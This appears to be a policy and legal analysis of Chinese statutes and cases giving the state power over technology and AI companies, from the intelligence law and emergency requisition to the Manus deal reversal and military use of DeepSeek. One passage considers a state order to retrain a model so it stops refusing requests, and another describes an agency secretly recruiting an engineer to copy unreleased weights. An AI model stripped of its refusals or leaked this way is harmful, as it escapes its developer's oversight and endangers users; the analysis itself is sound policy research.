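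Article 48 sets a fine of 50,000 to 500,000 yuan for a company that refuses, and 10,000 to 100,000 yuan for the people responsible. The maximum fine for a company is about $74,000 at the April 2026 exchange rate, which is trivial for a leading developer. The fines alone seem unlikely to determine whether a large company complies, and the threat of detention under the other statutes probably matters more to its managers.

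Article 36 bars a company from giving data stored in China to a foreign court or law enforcement agency without approval from the Chinese authorities. A developer could therefore have to give Chinese investigators records that it is barred from giving to American or European ones.

### Requisition in an emergency

None of the five statutes gives officials a general power to take over a company's equipment in peacetime. The Emergency Response Law, which dates from 2007 and was revised with effect from 1 November 2024, comes closer. It covers natural disasters, accidents, public health emergencies and "social security incidents", meaning events such as riots or terrorist attacks. Governments at county level and above, and their departments, may requisition equipment, facilities, premises, vehicles and other property to meet urgent needs, even if no one has declared a state of emergency or ordered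 mobilization.

The government must return the property after use or once the emergency response ends, and pay fair and reasonable compensation. Authorities can order an organization that disobeys lawful orders to comply, and penalize it if serious consequences follow. The law leaves much of the procedure open. During the final debate in June 2024, some legislators, local governments and members of the public wanted the bill to specify requisition procedures, compensation standards and deadlines for returning property. The responsible committee replied that the bill already covered the conditions for requisition, return and compensation, and that local authorities could settle the details, according to the official drafting reports in NPC Observer's collection. Two data centers in different provinces could therefore face different procedures in the same emergency.

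Officials would have little use for an AI developer's chips in most disasters, but they might need them after a serious cyberattack. Article 59 of the Cybersecurity Law applies the Emergency Response Law to emergencies caused by cybersecurity incidents, so a city whose hospitals or power grid had been attacked might requisition computing facilities to restore services. Article 60 lets the State Council approve temporary restrictions on network communications in particular regions to protect national security or public order. These restrictions, which also require no mobilization decision, could cut users off from a developer's models.

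According to the drafting reports, the Emergency Response Law is the general statute in its field, and specialized laws take priority where they apply. The law would be poorly suited to war preparations because its requisition power is used in response to an incident and ends when the incident does. The mobilization law would suit a government preparing for a conflict with Taiwan much better.

### Police inspections since October 2026

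On 1 October 2026, new Ministry of Public Security measures on cyberspace security inspections replaced rules from 2018 and gave police another means of access to technology companies. The revised mobilization law took effect the same day, but there is no sign that the ministry coordinated the timing, and several unrelated regulations also took effect then.

The measures apply to network operators, data processors and providers of data centers and internet services, among others. 中国网's *10月新规来了！这些与你的生活息息相关* (2026), a report on a state news site, lists some of the 11 matters that inspectors focus on. They include whether a company:

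- fulfills its "primary responsibility for algorithm security", with management systems and technical measures for algorithmic recommendation;
- meets its obligations on data security and personal information;
- provides technical support and assistance to police who are protecting national security, preventing and investigating terrorism, or investigating crimes.

The previous rules, translated in DigiChina's *Regulations on Internet Security Supervision and Inspection by Public Security Bodies*, already covered technical support to police, along with matters such as network registration and user logs. The main additions are data processing, personal information and algorithms, which now come "more explicitly" under inspection, according to MLex's *China expands police cybersecurity inspections of data, algorithms under new rules* (2026).

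The algorithm item is the most relevant one for AI developers. China's 2022 rules on "algorithmic recommendation" cover algorithms that generate content as well as those that rank videos in an app, so police could examine how a chatbot's developer controls its outputs. Inspections will probably focus on prohibited content and fraud, as most Chinese internet regulation does. Inspectors might also find weak safety practices, but there is no indication that police have the expertise to judge whether a model is misaligned.

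Inspectors can check a company online or visit it in person. A consultation draft of the measures described online checks such as scanning for software flaws and testing how well a company screens content. According to the ministry's statement on Xinhua's website, the final measures require police at city level or above to organize intrusive remote checks such as penetration testing, in which inspectors try to break into a system. Depending on the results, police can order corrections, send a warning letter or impose penalties.

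The same statement stresses police restraint. Before visiting companies in a regulated industry, police must notify the internet regulator and the industry's own regulator, and carry out joint inspections where possible to reduce the burden on business. Officers must keep trade secrets and personal information confidential. The measures also set security requirements for outside technical firms that police hire. This is a sensible precaution if those firms could see a developer's unreleased models.

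The measures are only a ministry rule, so they matter because they make existing duties easier to enforce. Under Article 30 of the Cybersecurity Law, police find out whether a company is willing to help when they ask it for something. An inspection lets them check earlier whether the company has staff and procedures ready. Police who inspect a developer may also learn how it stores its data and where its servers are. The mobilization potential survey would collect some of the same facts, but the measures do not make the inspection part of that survey, and the confidentiality rules may restrict sharing.

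### The main provisions compared

The table uses the current article numbers. "State security" means the state security organs.

| Law and article | Trigger | Who may demand what | Main limit | Penalty for refusing or obstructing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counter-Espionage Law, 26, 32 and 41 | Espionage investigation | State security: evidence, data, support from internet companies | Only what the task requires; use only for counter-espionage | Data Security Law fines; up to 10 days' detention and 30,000 yuan for obstruction |
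| National Security Law, 77 and 79 | None needed | State security, police, military bodies: necessary support | No excess or abuse of powers | Left to other laws |
| National Security Law, 65 | War, emergency or mobilization | Crisis agencies: special measures that add duties | Proportionality (66); basis in law or a Standing Committee provision | Left to other laws |
| Cybersecurity Law, 30 | National security work or criminal investigation | Police, state security: technical support | Activity must be lawful | 50,000 to 500,000 yuan in the 2016 text |
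| National Intelligence Law, 7 and 14 | Intelligence work | State security, police and military intelligence: necessary support | Legality and rights (8, 19) | Up to 15 days' detention for obstruction (28) |
| National Intelligence Law, 16 and 17 | Intelligence task | Same agencies: entry, files, requisition of premises and equipment | Approval for entry and files; return and compensation for requisition | Same as above |
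| Data Security Law, 35 | National security work or criminal investigation | Police, state security: data | Strict approval procedures | 50,000 to 500,000 yuan |
| Emergency Response Law, 12 | Disaster, accident, health emergency or social security incident | County government or above: equipment, premises, other property | Urgent need; return and compensation | Order to comply; penalties if consequences are serious |
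| Police inspection measures, 2026 | Routine or special inspection | Police: access to check algorithm, data and assistance duties | Confidentiality; city-level police for intrusive remote tests | Correction order, warning letter or penalties under higher law |

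## Can a Chinese company refuse? The dispute from 2017 to 2026

None of these statutes gives a company an express right to decline a demand. Whether a company could decline anyway became an international question in 2018 and 2019, when Western governments were deciding whether to let Huawei, the Chinese telecoms equipment maker, build their mobile networks. Much of that dispute carries over to AI, because asking Huawei to build a backdoor into its equipment is a lot like asking an AI developer to alter its model.

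### First readings and Huawei's defense

Tanner (2017), an American specialist on Chinese policing, described the law in *Beijing’s New National Intelligence Law* as a shift from "defense" to "offense". The Counter-Espionage Law had obliged companies to help stop foreign spies, whereas the new law obliged them to help China gather intelligence. Tanner also noted that many of the powers then alarming journalists, such as entering restricted premises and examining files, already existed in other statutes. *China’s intelligence law and the country’s future intelligence competitions* (Government of Canada), an early analysis from Canada's intelligence service, similarly found that the law codified existing practice, though it also added significant new principles.

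A Chinese law professor quoted in The Diplomat (2019) argued that national intelligence work must be defensive. According to the article, even this reading obliges citizens to spy on one another and leaves open only when they may begin.

In May 2018 Huawei gave the US telecoms regulator, the Federal Communications Commission, a 37-page legal declaration by the Chinese law firm Zhong Lun. The regulator was considering a ban on spending federal subsidies on equipment from suppliers it judged a security risk. Yang (2019), in *Is Huawei compelled by Chinese law to help with espionage?*, picked out four of the declaration's claims:

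1. No law empowers the authorities to demand a backdoor (a hidden route into a system), so Huawei has no duty to install one.
2. Chinese law protects a company's legitimate interests against intelligence agents.
3. The National Intelligence Law does not cover Huawei's subsidiaries and employees outside China.
4. The authorities may demand help with counter-espionage only for clear and specific goals.

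Chinese officials backed the company. A Foreign Ministry spokesperson said that Chinese institutions do not require backdoors, according to Sinopsis' *Lawfare by proxy*. In March 2019 Zhang Yesui, a vice-minister of foreign affairs, said that China asks its companies to obey local laws abroad. But Zhang also said that organizations and citizens are obliged to assist national intelligence work.

That is hard to reconcile with testimony that John Suffolk, Huawei's cybersecurity chief, gave to a British parliamentary committee. He said no Chinese law obliged Huawei to work with the government on "anything whatsoever", according to the South China Morning Post's *Huawei not bound by Chinese spy laws*. He added that Huawei had asked the Chinese government to clarify the law because its wording was unclear. A company that relies on the government to explain a law is badly placed to dispute the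 government's interpretation later.

Huawei also claimed support from the London law firm Clifford Chance. The Register (2019) described a company letter to the UK Parliament as citing a Clifford Chance study of Chinese law, but the firm had reviewed Zhong Lun's work. It called the analysis sound but said it was not authorized to advise on Chinese law. Sinopsis, a Czech group that studies China, noted that one of the declaration's authors was an officially praised Communist Party member, and that Chinese lawyers who openly challenge the Party risk disbarment and prison. Party membership does not make a legal argument wrong, but a lawyer in Beijing would have found it very hard to publish the opposite conclusion, so the declaration is weak evidence of what Chinese lawyers think in private.

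Donald Clarke, an American scholar of Chinese law, answered the declaration in March 2019 with more than ten single-spaced pages of analysis. In remarks reproduced in the blog post *Huawei - Taking a Fall, Hoping for a Call* (2019), he said he found Zhong Lun's arguments unconvincing but acknowledged that Jacques deLisle, a colleague at the University of Pennsylvania, had submitted a statement largely supporting Huawei.

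Pieke (2019) pointed out in a statement to the German parliament that Huawei's analysis left out the "State Security Law", presumably the National Security Law of 2015. This omission is serious because that law's duty of support applies even without an investigation or intelligence task.

### What "in accordance with the law" limits

Huawei's best argument depends on the phrase "in accordance with the law" in Article 7 of the National Intelligence Law. If the phrase means that a company must provide only the kinds of help that another law specifies, nobody can demand a backdoor, because no Chinese statute mentions one. Zhong Lun added that the law does not compel "malicious activities", which would breach the Constitution's protection of privacy.

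Lester Ross, a Beijing partner at the American law firm WilmerHale, told Yang that this was "disingenuous" because it avoided the larger question of how Huawei must cooperate. The law's wording also supports Huawei less than the declaration suggests. Article 14 lets agencies demand "necessary" support without listing the kinds, so a demand could be lawful even if no statute names it. Article 40 of the Constitution protects the privacy of correspondence but makes an exception for state security and criminal investigations.

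Tanner objected that the law never defines "intelligence" or "intelligence work". By comparison, Executive Order 12333, a basic authority for US intelligence collection, contains detailed definitions and prohibitions. The Chinese law ties intelligence work to Xi Jinping's "comprehensive" concept of national security, which covers economic, social and technological matters as well as military ones. Because an agency's lawful purposes are so broad, requiring it to act lawfully does little to restrict it.

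Jeremy Daum, of the translation site China Law Translate, reads Article 7 more cautiously, finding it far from clear that the drafters intended it to require active participation in gathering information. On this reading, a company might have to answer questions and keep secrets without having to collect anything new. But Daum also argues that the wording matters less than the state's wider power over companies, which puts him close to Huawei's critics. Cory (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, concedes that the cautious reading may be right but sets it aside because no independent court could hold the state to it.

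The phrase probably helps superiors discipline officers who skip the required approvals. It helps a company much less unless someone other than the agency can decide what the law permits.

### Reach over foreign subsidiaries

The Cybersecurity Law applies within China, but the National Intelligence Law has no such territorial limit. This difference was the starting point for Mannheimer Swartling's *Applicability of Chinese National Intelligence Law to Chinese and non-Chinese Entities* (2019). The Swedish law firm found three ways in which the law could affect a Chinese company's subsidiary abroad:

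- Chinese authorities could treat the subsidiary as part of an "organization" with its headquarters in China.
- Chinese citizens who work for the subsidiary owe the duty personally.
- The parent company can give the subsidiary instructions or replace its managers.

Control does not normally run the other way, so a foreign parent with a subsidiary in China would fall outside the law.

Mannheimer Swartling worked from an English translation and applied public international law. It expressly did not interpret the statute under China's own legal system, and it did not examine what the duty requires a company to do. Its third route is still persuasive because it relies on ordinary corporate control and would work under almost any reading of Article 7. Even if Zhong Lun is right about jurisdiction, that might not give much protection to a subsidiary whose parent is in Shenzhen.

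The May 2017 draft of the law listed enterprises among those that had to help, but the final text lists only "organizations" and citizens. Tanner saw the change as a concession that softened the law, though he doubted that it would bring foreign businesses much relief. Mannheimer Swartling read "organizations" as a deliberate catch-all, as did Carlsson (2025) in *Kinas underrättelselag*, a brief from the Swedish National China Centre. The second interpretation is more convincing because a company is an organization in the ordinary sense, and nobody in the dispute seems to have argued that companies inside China are exempt.

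Paul Haswell, a partner at the law firm Pinsent Masons in Hong Kong, called the territorial argument a "red herring". He told Yang that a company that refuses the state will face consequences, "be they legal or more sinister", whatever the statute says.

### Going to court

Huawei told the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) that a company could seek "judicial relief" from excessive demands. The FCC's order *Protecting Against National Security Threats to the Communications Supply Chain* (2020) rejected this argument because Chinese courts are not independent of the Party. The order quoted Zhou Qiang, then president of China's Supreme People's Court, warning judges to resist Western ideas such as "judicial independence". It also cited a US government filing on the requirement that judges support the Party's leadership to be appointed.

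Chinese statutes give companies some formal recourse. The Administrative Litigation Law lets them sue agencies over many decisions, including requisition of property, but excludes acts of state in areas such as defense and foreign affairs. An intelligence agency would have a good chance of persuading a court that the exclusion applied.

Tanner warned that a complaint under the National Intelligence Law might go only to the agency concerned, and found no procedure for filing a lawsuit. A lawyer could also be hard to find, because rules from 2016 punish lawyers for statements that the authorities consider a threat to national security.

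A partner at a Chinese law firm told Yang anonymously that China "does not have such a litigation path", contrasting it with the US, where Microsoft won an appeal against the Department of Justice over data stored in Dublin. Congress then undid Microsoft's victory by passing a law that forces companies to hand over data held abroad. But Microsoft had been able to fight the demand in public, and the government had to change the law to overcome its challenge.

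The argument that Chinese courts offer no effective remedy is strong, but it is based on how the courts work in general. Nobody in the dispute gave an example of a company that challenged an intelligence demand in court and lost.

### Is there a known refusal?

Yang found no public example of a company that had refused such a request, other than by leaving China. Google closed its Chinese search engine in 2010 after the government pressed it to censor results. The FCC noted that a company headquartered in China probably could not leave in the same way.

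Huawei tried to use the lack of cases in its defense. According to The Register, it told the UK Parliament in a letter that no sanctions exist against a company that has refused to install a backdoor. If this means that no law provides a penalty, it is hard to reconcile with Article 28, which allows detention for obstructing intelligence work. If it means that the authorities have never punished anyone, that may be because nobody has refused, or because both sides kept the matter secret. A Zhong Lun spokesperson said that it was normal to have no published precedent because such cases are rare.

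Compliance is easier to document than refusal. The journalist Shi Tao received a ten-year prison sentence in 2005 after Yahoo gave the authorities information about his emails. But the comparison is somewhat unfair to Huawei, because a company's help can become public when prosecutors use the evidence, whereas an agency that quietly drops a demand leaves no public trace.

Carlsson argues that refusing is difficult because of basic power relations and custom rather than any statute, and that the 2017 law therefore changed little in practice for Chinese citizens. Sinopsis also considers refusal nearly impossible, whatever the statutes say. If they are right, a favorable court ruling on Article 7 would do little to help a company, because officials would still control its licenses, contracts and access to state finance.

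### What foreign institutions relied on

Western governments tend to cite the intelligence law when they explain their decisions in public. Sinopsis suggests they do so because a published statute is easier to point to than the workings of the Chinese political system or classified reports of actual incidents. Article 7's prominence in official documents is therefore a poor measure of the article's importance.

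In June 2020, the FCC barred telecoms companies from spending federal subsidies on Huawei equipment. It based its view of Chinese law on the wording of the intelligence law, Tanner, Mannheimer Swartling and the views of other US agencies. It also quoted Jerome Cohen, a law professor at New York University, who said there was "no way Huawei can resist any order" from the Chinese state or the Party. Huawei had promised to refuse any request for customer data, but the FCC thought resistance would probably be futile. Huawei's expert on Chinese law had conceded that his opinion did not take political realities into account. The FCC also reviewed classified information but found the public evidence sufficient. It concluded that the legal risk supported its decision even if a more benign reading of the law was possible.

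The US Supreme Court dealt with Chinese law more briefly in *TikTok v. Garland*, decided on 17 January 2025. The Court upheld an act of Congress that required ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent company, to sell the app's US operations or lose access to the American market. It accepted that Chinese law requires ByteDance to assist with intelligence work, citing a congressional report and documents the parties had filed. It did not examine what "in accordance with the law" means or whether ByteDance could refuse.

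TikTok argued that China was unlikely to use the company to collect Americans' data. The justices deferred to the US government's judgment that China might do so, because they found it a reasonable inference from substantial evidence. They did not require proof that China had already done it. They based their decision on the public record, without relying on the classified evidence the government had filed. The ruling therefore shows how far American courts will defer to a national security judgment, but it adds little evidence about Chinese practice.

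In April 2026 Cory testified to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. His evidence included the text of Articles 7 and 14 and a 2020 advisory in which the US Department of Homeland Security warned that Chinese data center operators might have to share data secretly with the state. He also observed that none of the major Chinese platforms in Southeast Asia publishes reports on government data requests. He mainly argued that outsiders cannot tell when the state gains access and that no independent court can prevent it. He acknowledged that it is impossible to determine from public evidence whether Beijing deliberately uses companies' overseas expansion to collect data.

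All three addressed how much risk the United States should accept, which takes less evidence to decide than how Chinese agencies use the law. Their sources also overlap. The FCC relied on a Swedish law firm's reading of an English translation, and Carlsson later repeated much of the same reasoning. Agreement among so many Western documents is therefore weaker confirmation than it looks. None of them includes a published order under Article 7 or Article 14.

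### A demand on an AI developer inside China

The argument about foreign subsidiaries does not apply to an AI developer in Hangzhou or Beijing. Zhang Yesui's assurance about obeying local laws does not help such a developer either, because the National Intelligence Law is the local law in China.

A developer has the least room to object when an agency wants user records. Wang Congwei, a partner at the Beijing Jingshi law firm, told Yang that Huawei "cannot refuse" when the authorities need data for national security or an investigation, because several laws require companies to help. Zhong Lun's claims about backdoors and foreign subsidiaries would not protect chat logs on a server in China.

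Unreleased model weights are files that already exist, so a demand for a copy looks more like a demand for records than for a backdoor. The developer could offer to run the model for the agency instead, but would have no realistic way to appeal if the agency insisted on a copy.

An order to retrain a model so that it stops refusing certain requests is the closest parallel to a backdoor. It would require engineers to build something new, no statute mentions it, and on Daum's cautious reading of Article 7 it might go beyond the duty to assist. The developer would have its strongest legal case against this kind of order, but the critics' point about the lack of an independent court still applies.

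The intelligence law makes no exception for a company that believes a change would make its model dangerous, so the developer would probably do better to bargain than to refuse on safety grounds. It could warn that a model with weakened refusals might leak or behave unpredictably, propose a more limited version, or ask the internet regulator for support. Officials who want a system that works have some reason to listen to the engineers who built it. This is inference, as there is no known public account of such a negotiation.

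An agency could also bypass the company's management. The FCC cited a 2012 congressional report's finding that Chinese intelligence services "need only recruit working-level technicians or managers". NCSC (2023), a bulletin from the US government's counterintelligence center, similarly warned American companies about their Chinese employees. At an AI company, an agency could ask one engineer with access to an unreleased model to copy the weights and keep the request secret, so executives who might have objected would not know about it.

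## How the state has used its power over technology companies, 2020 to 2026

In the best-documented cases since 2020, Chinese officials used health, securities, data and investment rules, or informal pressure, to get what they wanted from companies. They did not publicly cite the mobilization law or the National Intelligence Law in any of these cases. The cases are therefore good evidence of how far officials can go in peacetime and how readily companies comply, but weak evidence of how those two laws would operate. The cases may also be unrepresentative, because a demand under the intelligence law would normally stay secret.

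### Requisition during Covid-19

On 2 February 2020, the health bureau of Dali, a city in the southwestern province of Yunnan, requisitioned 598 boxes of face masks that a logistics company was carrying through the area. Companies in Chongqing, a city of 30 million people, had bought the masks abroad to help Chongqing's government fight Covid-19. *Dali apologizes for requisition of Chongqing masks* (Tan, 2020) reported that the bureau's notice cited Dali's public health emergency and "related laws". Chongqing, which had 389 confirmed cases that week compared with Dali's eight, asked for the masks back the next day, and Dali refused.

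The seizure caused national outrage, and Dali backed down within four days. It promised to return the 331 boxes it still had and paid 990,300 yuan (about $141,000) for those it had given to hospitals, community workers and police. The head of the health bureau lost the post at once. Later that month the province punished eight more officials and five Party and government units, according to *Several sanctioned for mask misallocation* (Li and Zhang, 2020). Xinhua's *Yunnan punishes officials over mask requisition amid epidemic fight* (2020) reported that the city's Party chief, mayor and a deputy mayor lost their posts.

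Chinese law allowed governments to requisition goods during the epidemic, but it probably did not allow this requisition. Zhao Peng, a legal scholar at China University of Political Science and Law, told Beijing News that a county-level government can requisition goods only within its own area. Zhao thought only the State Council could requisition goods in transit between regions. Officials elsewhere would have learned not to take other cities' supplies, but they had little reason to fear punishment for an ordinary requisition.

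A similar limit could matter for compute. A developer in Hangzhou may train its models in a data center in Inner Mongolia, and on Zhao's reading Hangzhou could not requisition those chips by itself in a health emergency. But Dali backed down because a more powerful government wanted the masks. A developer whose own city took its servers would need a similar ally, perhaps a ministry that relied on its models. Money would also make up for an interrupted training run less easily than for used masks. The Dali case is unusually well documented, with a public apology and disciplinary notices.

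Technology companies contributed to the pandemic response without any known requisition order. Ant Group, a financial affiliate of Alibaba, helped build the "health code" software that rated each user green, yellow or red and determined who could travel or enter buildings. In March 2020 the New York Times found that the software appeared to send users' locations to the police. Ant's open cooperation may be a better guide than the Dali case to how an AI developer would behave in an emergency when the public supports the government's response.

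### Ant and Didi

Later in 2020 the state used its power against Ant, which was about to raise more than $34 billion by selling shares in Shanghai and Hong Kong. It would have been the largest share offering in history. In late October Ant's founder, Jack Ma, publicly criticized China's financial regulators. On 2 November four agencies summoned Ma and other executives, and the next day the Shanghai Stock Exchange suspended the listing. The exchange said changes in regulation might leave Ant unable to meet the listing requirements.

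Ant apologized to investors and agreed to restructure under the central bank's supervision. Ma gave up control of the company in January 2023, and that July regulators fined Ant and its subsidiaries about 7.1 billion yuan (nearly $1 billion). These events are well documented, but the motive for stopping the listing is less certain. Regulators had real concerns about Ant's lending business, while the Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed officials, that Xi Jinping personally made the decision.

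The state's intervention at Didi, China's largest ride-hailing company, was more closely tied to the security laws. Didi raised $4.4 billion in New York on 30 June 2021. Two days later, the internet regulator opened a cybersecurity review, citing the National Security Law and the Cybersecurity Law, and soon told app stores to remove Didi's app. On 16 July, as part of the review, officials from seven agencies began an inspection at the company's offices. The agencies included the Ministry of Public Security and the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service. The Ministry of State Security did not publicly invoke the intelligence law, and it is unknown whether it took anything away.

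In July 2022 the regulator fined Didi 8.026 billion yuan (about $1.2 billion) and two of its top executives 1 million yuan each, under the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and the privacy law. It accused Didi of pretending to comply while evading supervision and of creating serious national security risks, but kept the details of those risks secret. Didi, which had already left the New York Stock Exchange, accepted the decision. Its app returned to app stores in January 2023.

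Didi is probably the closest thing to a public case of a large Chinese technology company defying officials. According to press reports, regulators urged it to delay its New York listing and it went ahead anyway. Didi's penalty was far larger than any fine for refusing to hand over data. An AI developer that resisted an intelligence demand would have to consider both the penalty for refusing and every other rule that regulators could enforce against it.

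### Travel limits on AI staff

DeepSeek became famous in January 2025 with R1, a model that works through problems in written steps before answering. Within weeks, officials in Zhejiang, its home province, were reportedly screening potential investors before they could meet its managers. The Information, an American technology publication, reported in March that High-Flyer, the hedge fund that owns DeepSeek, was holding the passports of key research staff to stop them from leaving the country without approval. According to NDTV's *DeepSeek Asks Staff Not To Leave China, Takes Away Passports*, the same report also described the government as directly involved in deciding who could invest.

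It was unclear whether DeepSeek or the authorities had imposed the limits on employees' travel, according to The Decoder's *Chinese AI jewel Deepseek reportedly restricts employee travel amid AI security concerns*. This matters because if an employer holds passports at an official's informal request, an engineer has no government order to challenge.

In May 2026 the travel limits reportedly spread to leading AI professionals at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek. Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026) cited unnamed people who said that government agencies now required these professionals to get approval before going abroad. Reuters could not immediately confirm this, according to *China Restricts Overseas Travel for Top AI Talent at Alibaba and DeepSeek* (Ghosh, 2026).

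The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* reported that the stated reason for the travel curbs was that the researchers' work could give them access to state or commercial secrets. It described the passport requirement as an informal exit ban with no judicial review, which employers sometimes presented as company policy and sometimes as government guidance. It also reported that in late April the economic planning commission and other agencies had told leading AI companies, including Moonshot, StepFun and ByteDance, to reject American capital unless they had clearance. None of these accounts included a published order.

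New State Council rules that took effect on 15 September gave some exit bans a clearer legal basis. According to The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026), the rules allow exit bans on citizens who break rules on technology imports and exports. They also allow bans of six months to three years on people who return after illegal activities abroad. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist at the National University of Singapore, warned that officials could define the offenses vaguely and change them easily.

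Two weeks later Bloomberg reported that some AI and semiconductor executives had learned that their spouses and children also needed approval, even for short trips. Newtalk, a Taiwanese news site that summarized the report, added that the measures did not ban all travel and might not apply to every family. The new rules on technology exports do not obviously cover these relatives, because the ban in them applies to people who have violated the rules in ways that could harm China's industrial or technological security.

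These reports rely heavily on anonymous sources, but several newsrooms have described a consistent pattern over 18 months, so the limits are probably real, though their exact scope is uncertain. The limits show that the state can keep an AI company's staff within reach in peacetime. Making those engineers work on a project they dislike would be a different and harder task. The limits also make it harder for Chinese researchers to work with foreign colleagues, including those who study AI safety.

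### The reversal of Meta's purchase of Manus

Manus is an AI agent, a program that plans and carries out tasks for its users. Engineers at a Beijing company developed an early version, and in mid-2025 the business moved its headquarters and core team to Singapore. That December the American company Meta announced that it was buying Manus. The companies never disclosed a price, but press estimates ranged from $2 billion to $2.5 billion.

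China's Ministry of Commerce said on 8 January 2026 that it would assess whether Meta's deal with Manus complied with rules on technology exports, data transfers and investment. In March the economic planning commission summoned two of Manus's founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, to Beijing. Officials then told them they could not leave China during the review, according to a Financial Times report summarized in The Standard's *China bars Manus co-founders from leaving country amid Meta deal review*. Meta said the deal fully complied with the law. A Foreign Ministry spokesperson was "unaware" of any exit ban, according to Caixin Global's *China Says It Has No Information on Reported Exit Ban Involving Manus* (2026).

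On 27 April the commission prohibited the purchase of Manus in a single sentence that did not name Meta, as OPB's *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026) reported. The commission ordered the parties to reverse the deal. CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster, described the government as supporting international business, provided that companies follow the necessary legal procedures.

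The authorities used China's foreign investment review, which applies to deals that may affect national security. A review can go through three stages and end in approval, approval with conditions, or prohibition. American regulators have broadly similar powers over foreign purchases of American companies. In *The Meta-Manus deal*, Zhou (2026) judged that this was probably the first publicly reported prohibition of an AI acquisition under the Chinese review rules of 2021. The authorities gave no reasons in their order, but Zhou attributed the decision mainly to their fear of losing technology, data and skilled staff to an American competitor, and to their belief that Manus had moved to Singapore to avoid Chinese regulation.

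Chambers' *Offshore Shell, Onshore Roots*, an analysis by a Chinese disputes lawyer, distinguished the investment review, which the authorities had applied, from the rules they had only mentioned. It found no public decision that the Manus deal had breached export controls, and noted that China's export list covers only certain AI technologies. The order referred to the Manus "project" rather than a company, which may have let regulators treat the Beijing team, the technology and the Singapore business as one thing. If so, moving a company's registration abroad offers little protection when its engineers and research began in China.

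A company cannot appeal a security review decision to a higher agency or in court. It can negotiate before the decision by explaining the deal, changing it or accepting conditions. Chambers thought such talks had probably taken place and failed, though there is no public record of them. The two founders were also under an exit ban during the review, which would have given the company good reason to comply even if the ban was legally separate from the review.

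Manus complied and told users in August that it was separating from Meta. CNA's *AI firm Manus to resume 'independent' operations after China blocks Meta deal* (2026) attributed the deal's cancellation to the Chinese ban. Caixin's *Manus正式恢复独立运营 创始团队重新掌舵* (2026) reported that Manus became an independent company again on 1 September, with its founding team back in charge. Unnamed market sources told Caixin that Tencent and other earlier shareholders had bought the company back from Meta for $2 billion.

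The shares were easier to return than the data or the staff. Chambers questioned whether the companies could completely delete shared data or fully separate merged teams. Manus planned to delete some data from its months under Meta and left users to back it up and restore it themselves. Requisitioned model weights would be just as hard to return.

The Manus case is the best evidence so far of direct state power over an AI company, because the order, the reversal and the legal basis are all public. It also involves the economic planning commission, which the local mobilization offices answer to. But officials stopped a sale to a foreign buyer and did not ask Manus to build or hand over anything.

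### The data investigation of DeepSeek and Moonshot

In September 2026 the internet regulator began examining how the developers handled data. On 10 September Anthropic, an American AI company, published a report alleging that DeepSeek and Moonshot had sent their users' queries to its Claude models. Less than two weeks later, The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic* reported a Chinese investigation, citing unnamed sources. *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named* (Stan, 2026) noted that Alibaba was not the focus, although it had run a larger campaign.

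Regulators visited both companies and questioned executives and staff, according to Sputnik, a Russian state outlet summarizing Western reports. The regulators were reportedly worried that the companies had exposed sensitive military, police and business information to an American firm and broken China's data security rules. If the account is right, regulators thought soldiers and police officers might be typing sensitive material into commercial chatbots. These users would have been using a public service in the ordinary way, and the companies might not have known who they were.

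The investigation shows how quickly officials can get access to a developer when a data rule gives them a reason. Beijing suspected two of its best-known AI companies of endangering state information, so it does not treat its AI companies simply as extensions of the state.

### Militia units inside companies

The armed forces also reach companies through the militia, a part-time reserve force. CNN found in early 2024 that at least 16 large Chinese companies had set up "people's armed forces departments", the offices that organize militia work, over the previous year. All were state-owned except Yili, a private dairy company, so the trend looks broader than an effort to recruit programmers.

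Technology companies hosted militia units well before Thorne's account of "new-type" units. In 2011 the Financial Times described a cyber militia at Nanhao, a technology company in Hebei province. There appears to be no public evidence of a unit at DeepSeek or Moonshot, but an engineer at either company could still belong to a local militia.

China's defense and military service laws separately provide for militia service, which applies in peacetime. It is the closest of these cases to the mobilization system because it gives the army a list of people it can call on and some experience of working with them. The reports establish that units exist, but contain little about how often technology specialists train or whether the army has ever used a company's unit for work on AI models.

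### Military use of commercial AI models

A commercial model can reach the army in several ways:

- Military researchers download published weights and run the model themselves, perhaps without the developer knowing.
- A contractor builds a product around the model and sells it to the army.
- The developer runs a service for the army, adapts a model for it or lends it engineers.

Military use of a downloaded model is not evidence that its developer cooperated. In November 2024, Reuters reported that researchers at Chinese military institutions had adapted Llama, Meta's open model, for military intelligence work. Meta's license prohibited military use, and nobody suggested that Meta had helped. The same caution should apply when a military unit uses a model from DeepSeek or Alibaba, although a Chinese developer is far more exposed to requests for help.

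The broadest evidence comes from military purchasing. CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) covers 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts awarded in 2023 and 2024. The contracts went to 1,560 organizations, 338 of which won at least two. Nearly three-quarters of those 338 came from outside the traditional state defense sector, and most of that group had started business after 2010.

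Companies bid for such contracts, so the study is evidence that they supply the army willingly rather than under compulsion. If the army can buy AI from hundreds of suppliers, it has less need to force any one of them to help. But the notices leave out secret contracts and cover many kinds of AI besides large language models. The data also end just before DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, so they don't cover the army's response to it.

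In October 2025 Reuters reported on hundreds of research papers, patents and procurement records. Among these, about a dozen military tenders from that year mentioned DeepSeek, while only one mentioned Qwen, Alibaba's family of models. Norinco, a state arms maker, had presented a military vehicle that used DeepSeek's technology. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University claimed that a system based on DeepSeek could assess 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, compared with 48 hours for human planners.

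These records show strong military interest, but a tender does not prove that anyone delivered what the buyer wanted. The vehicle and the planning system could both have used DeepSeek's published weights. The university's claim about speed does not show whether the assessments were any good.

In June 2025 a senior US State Department official told Reuters that DeepSeek had willingly supported China's military and intelligence operations and would probably continue to do so. The official alleged that this support went beyond open access to DeepSeek's models and included technology services for military research institutions. The official also said DeepSeek appeared more than 150 times in procurement records of China's army and the wider defense industry.

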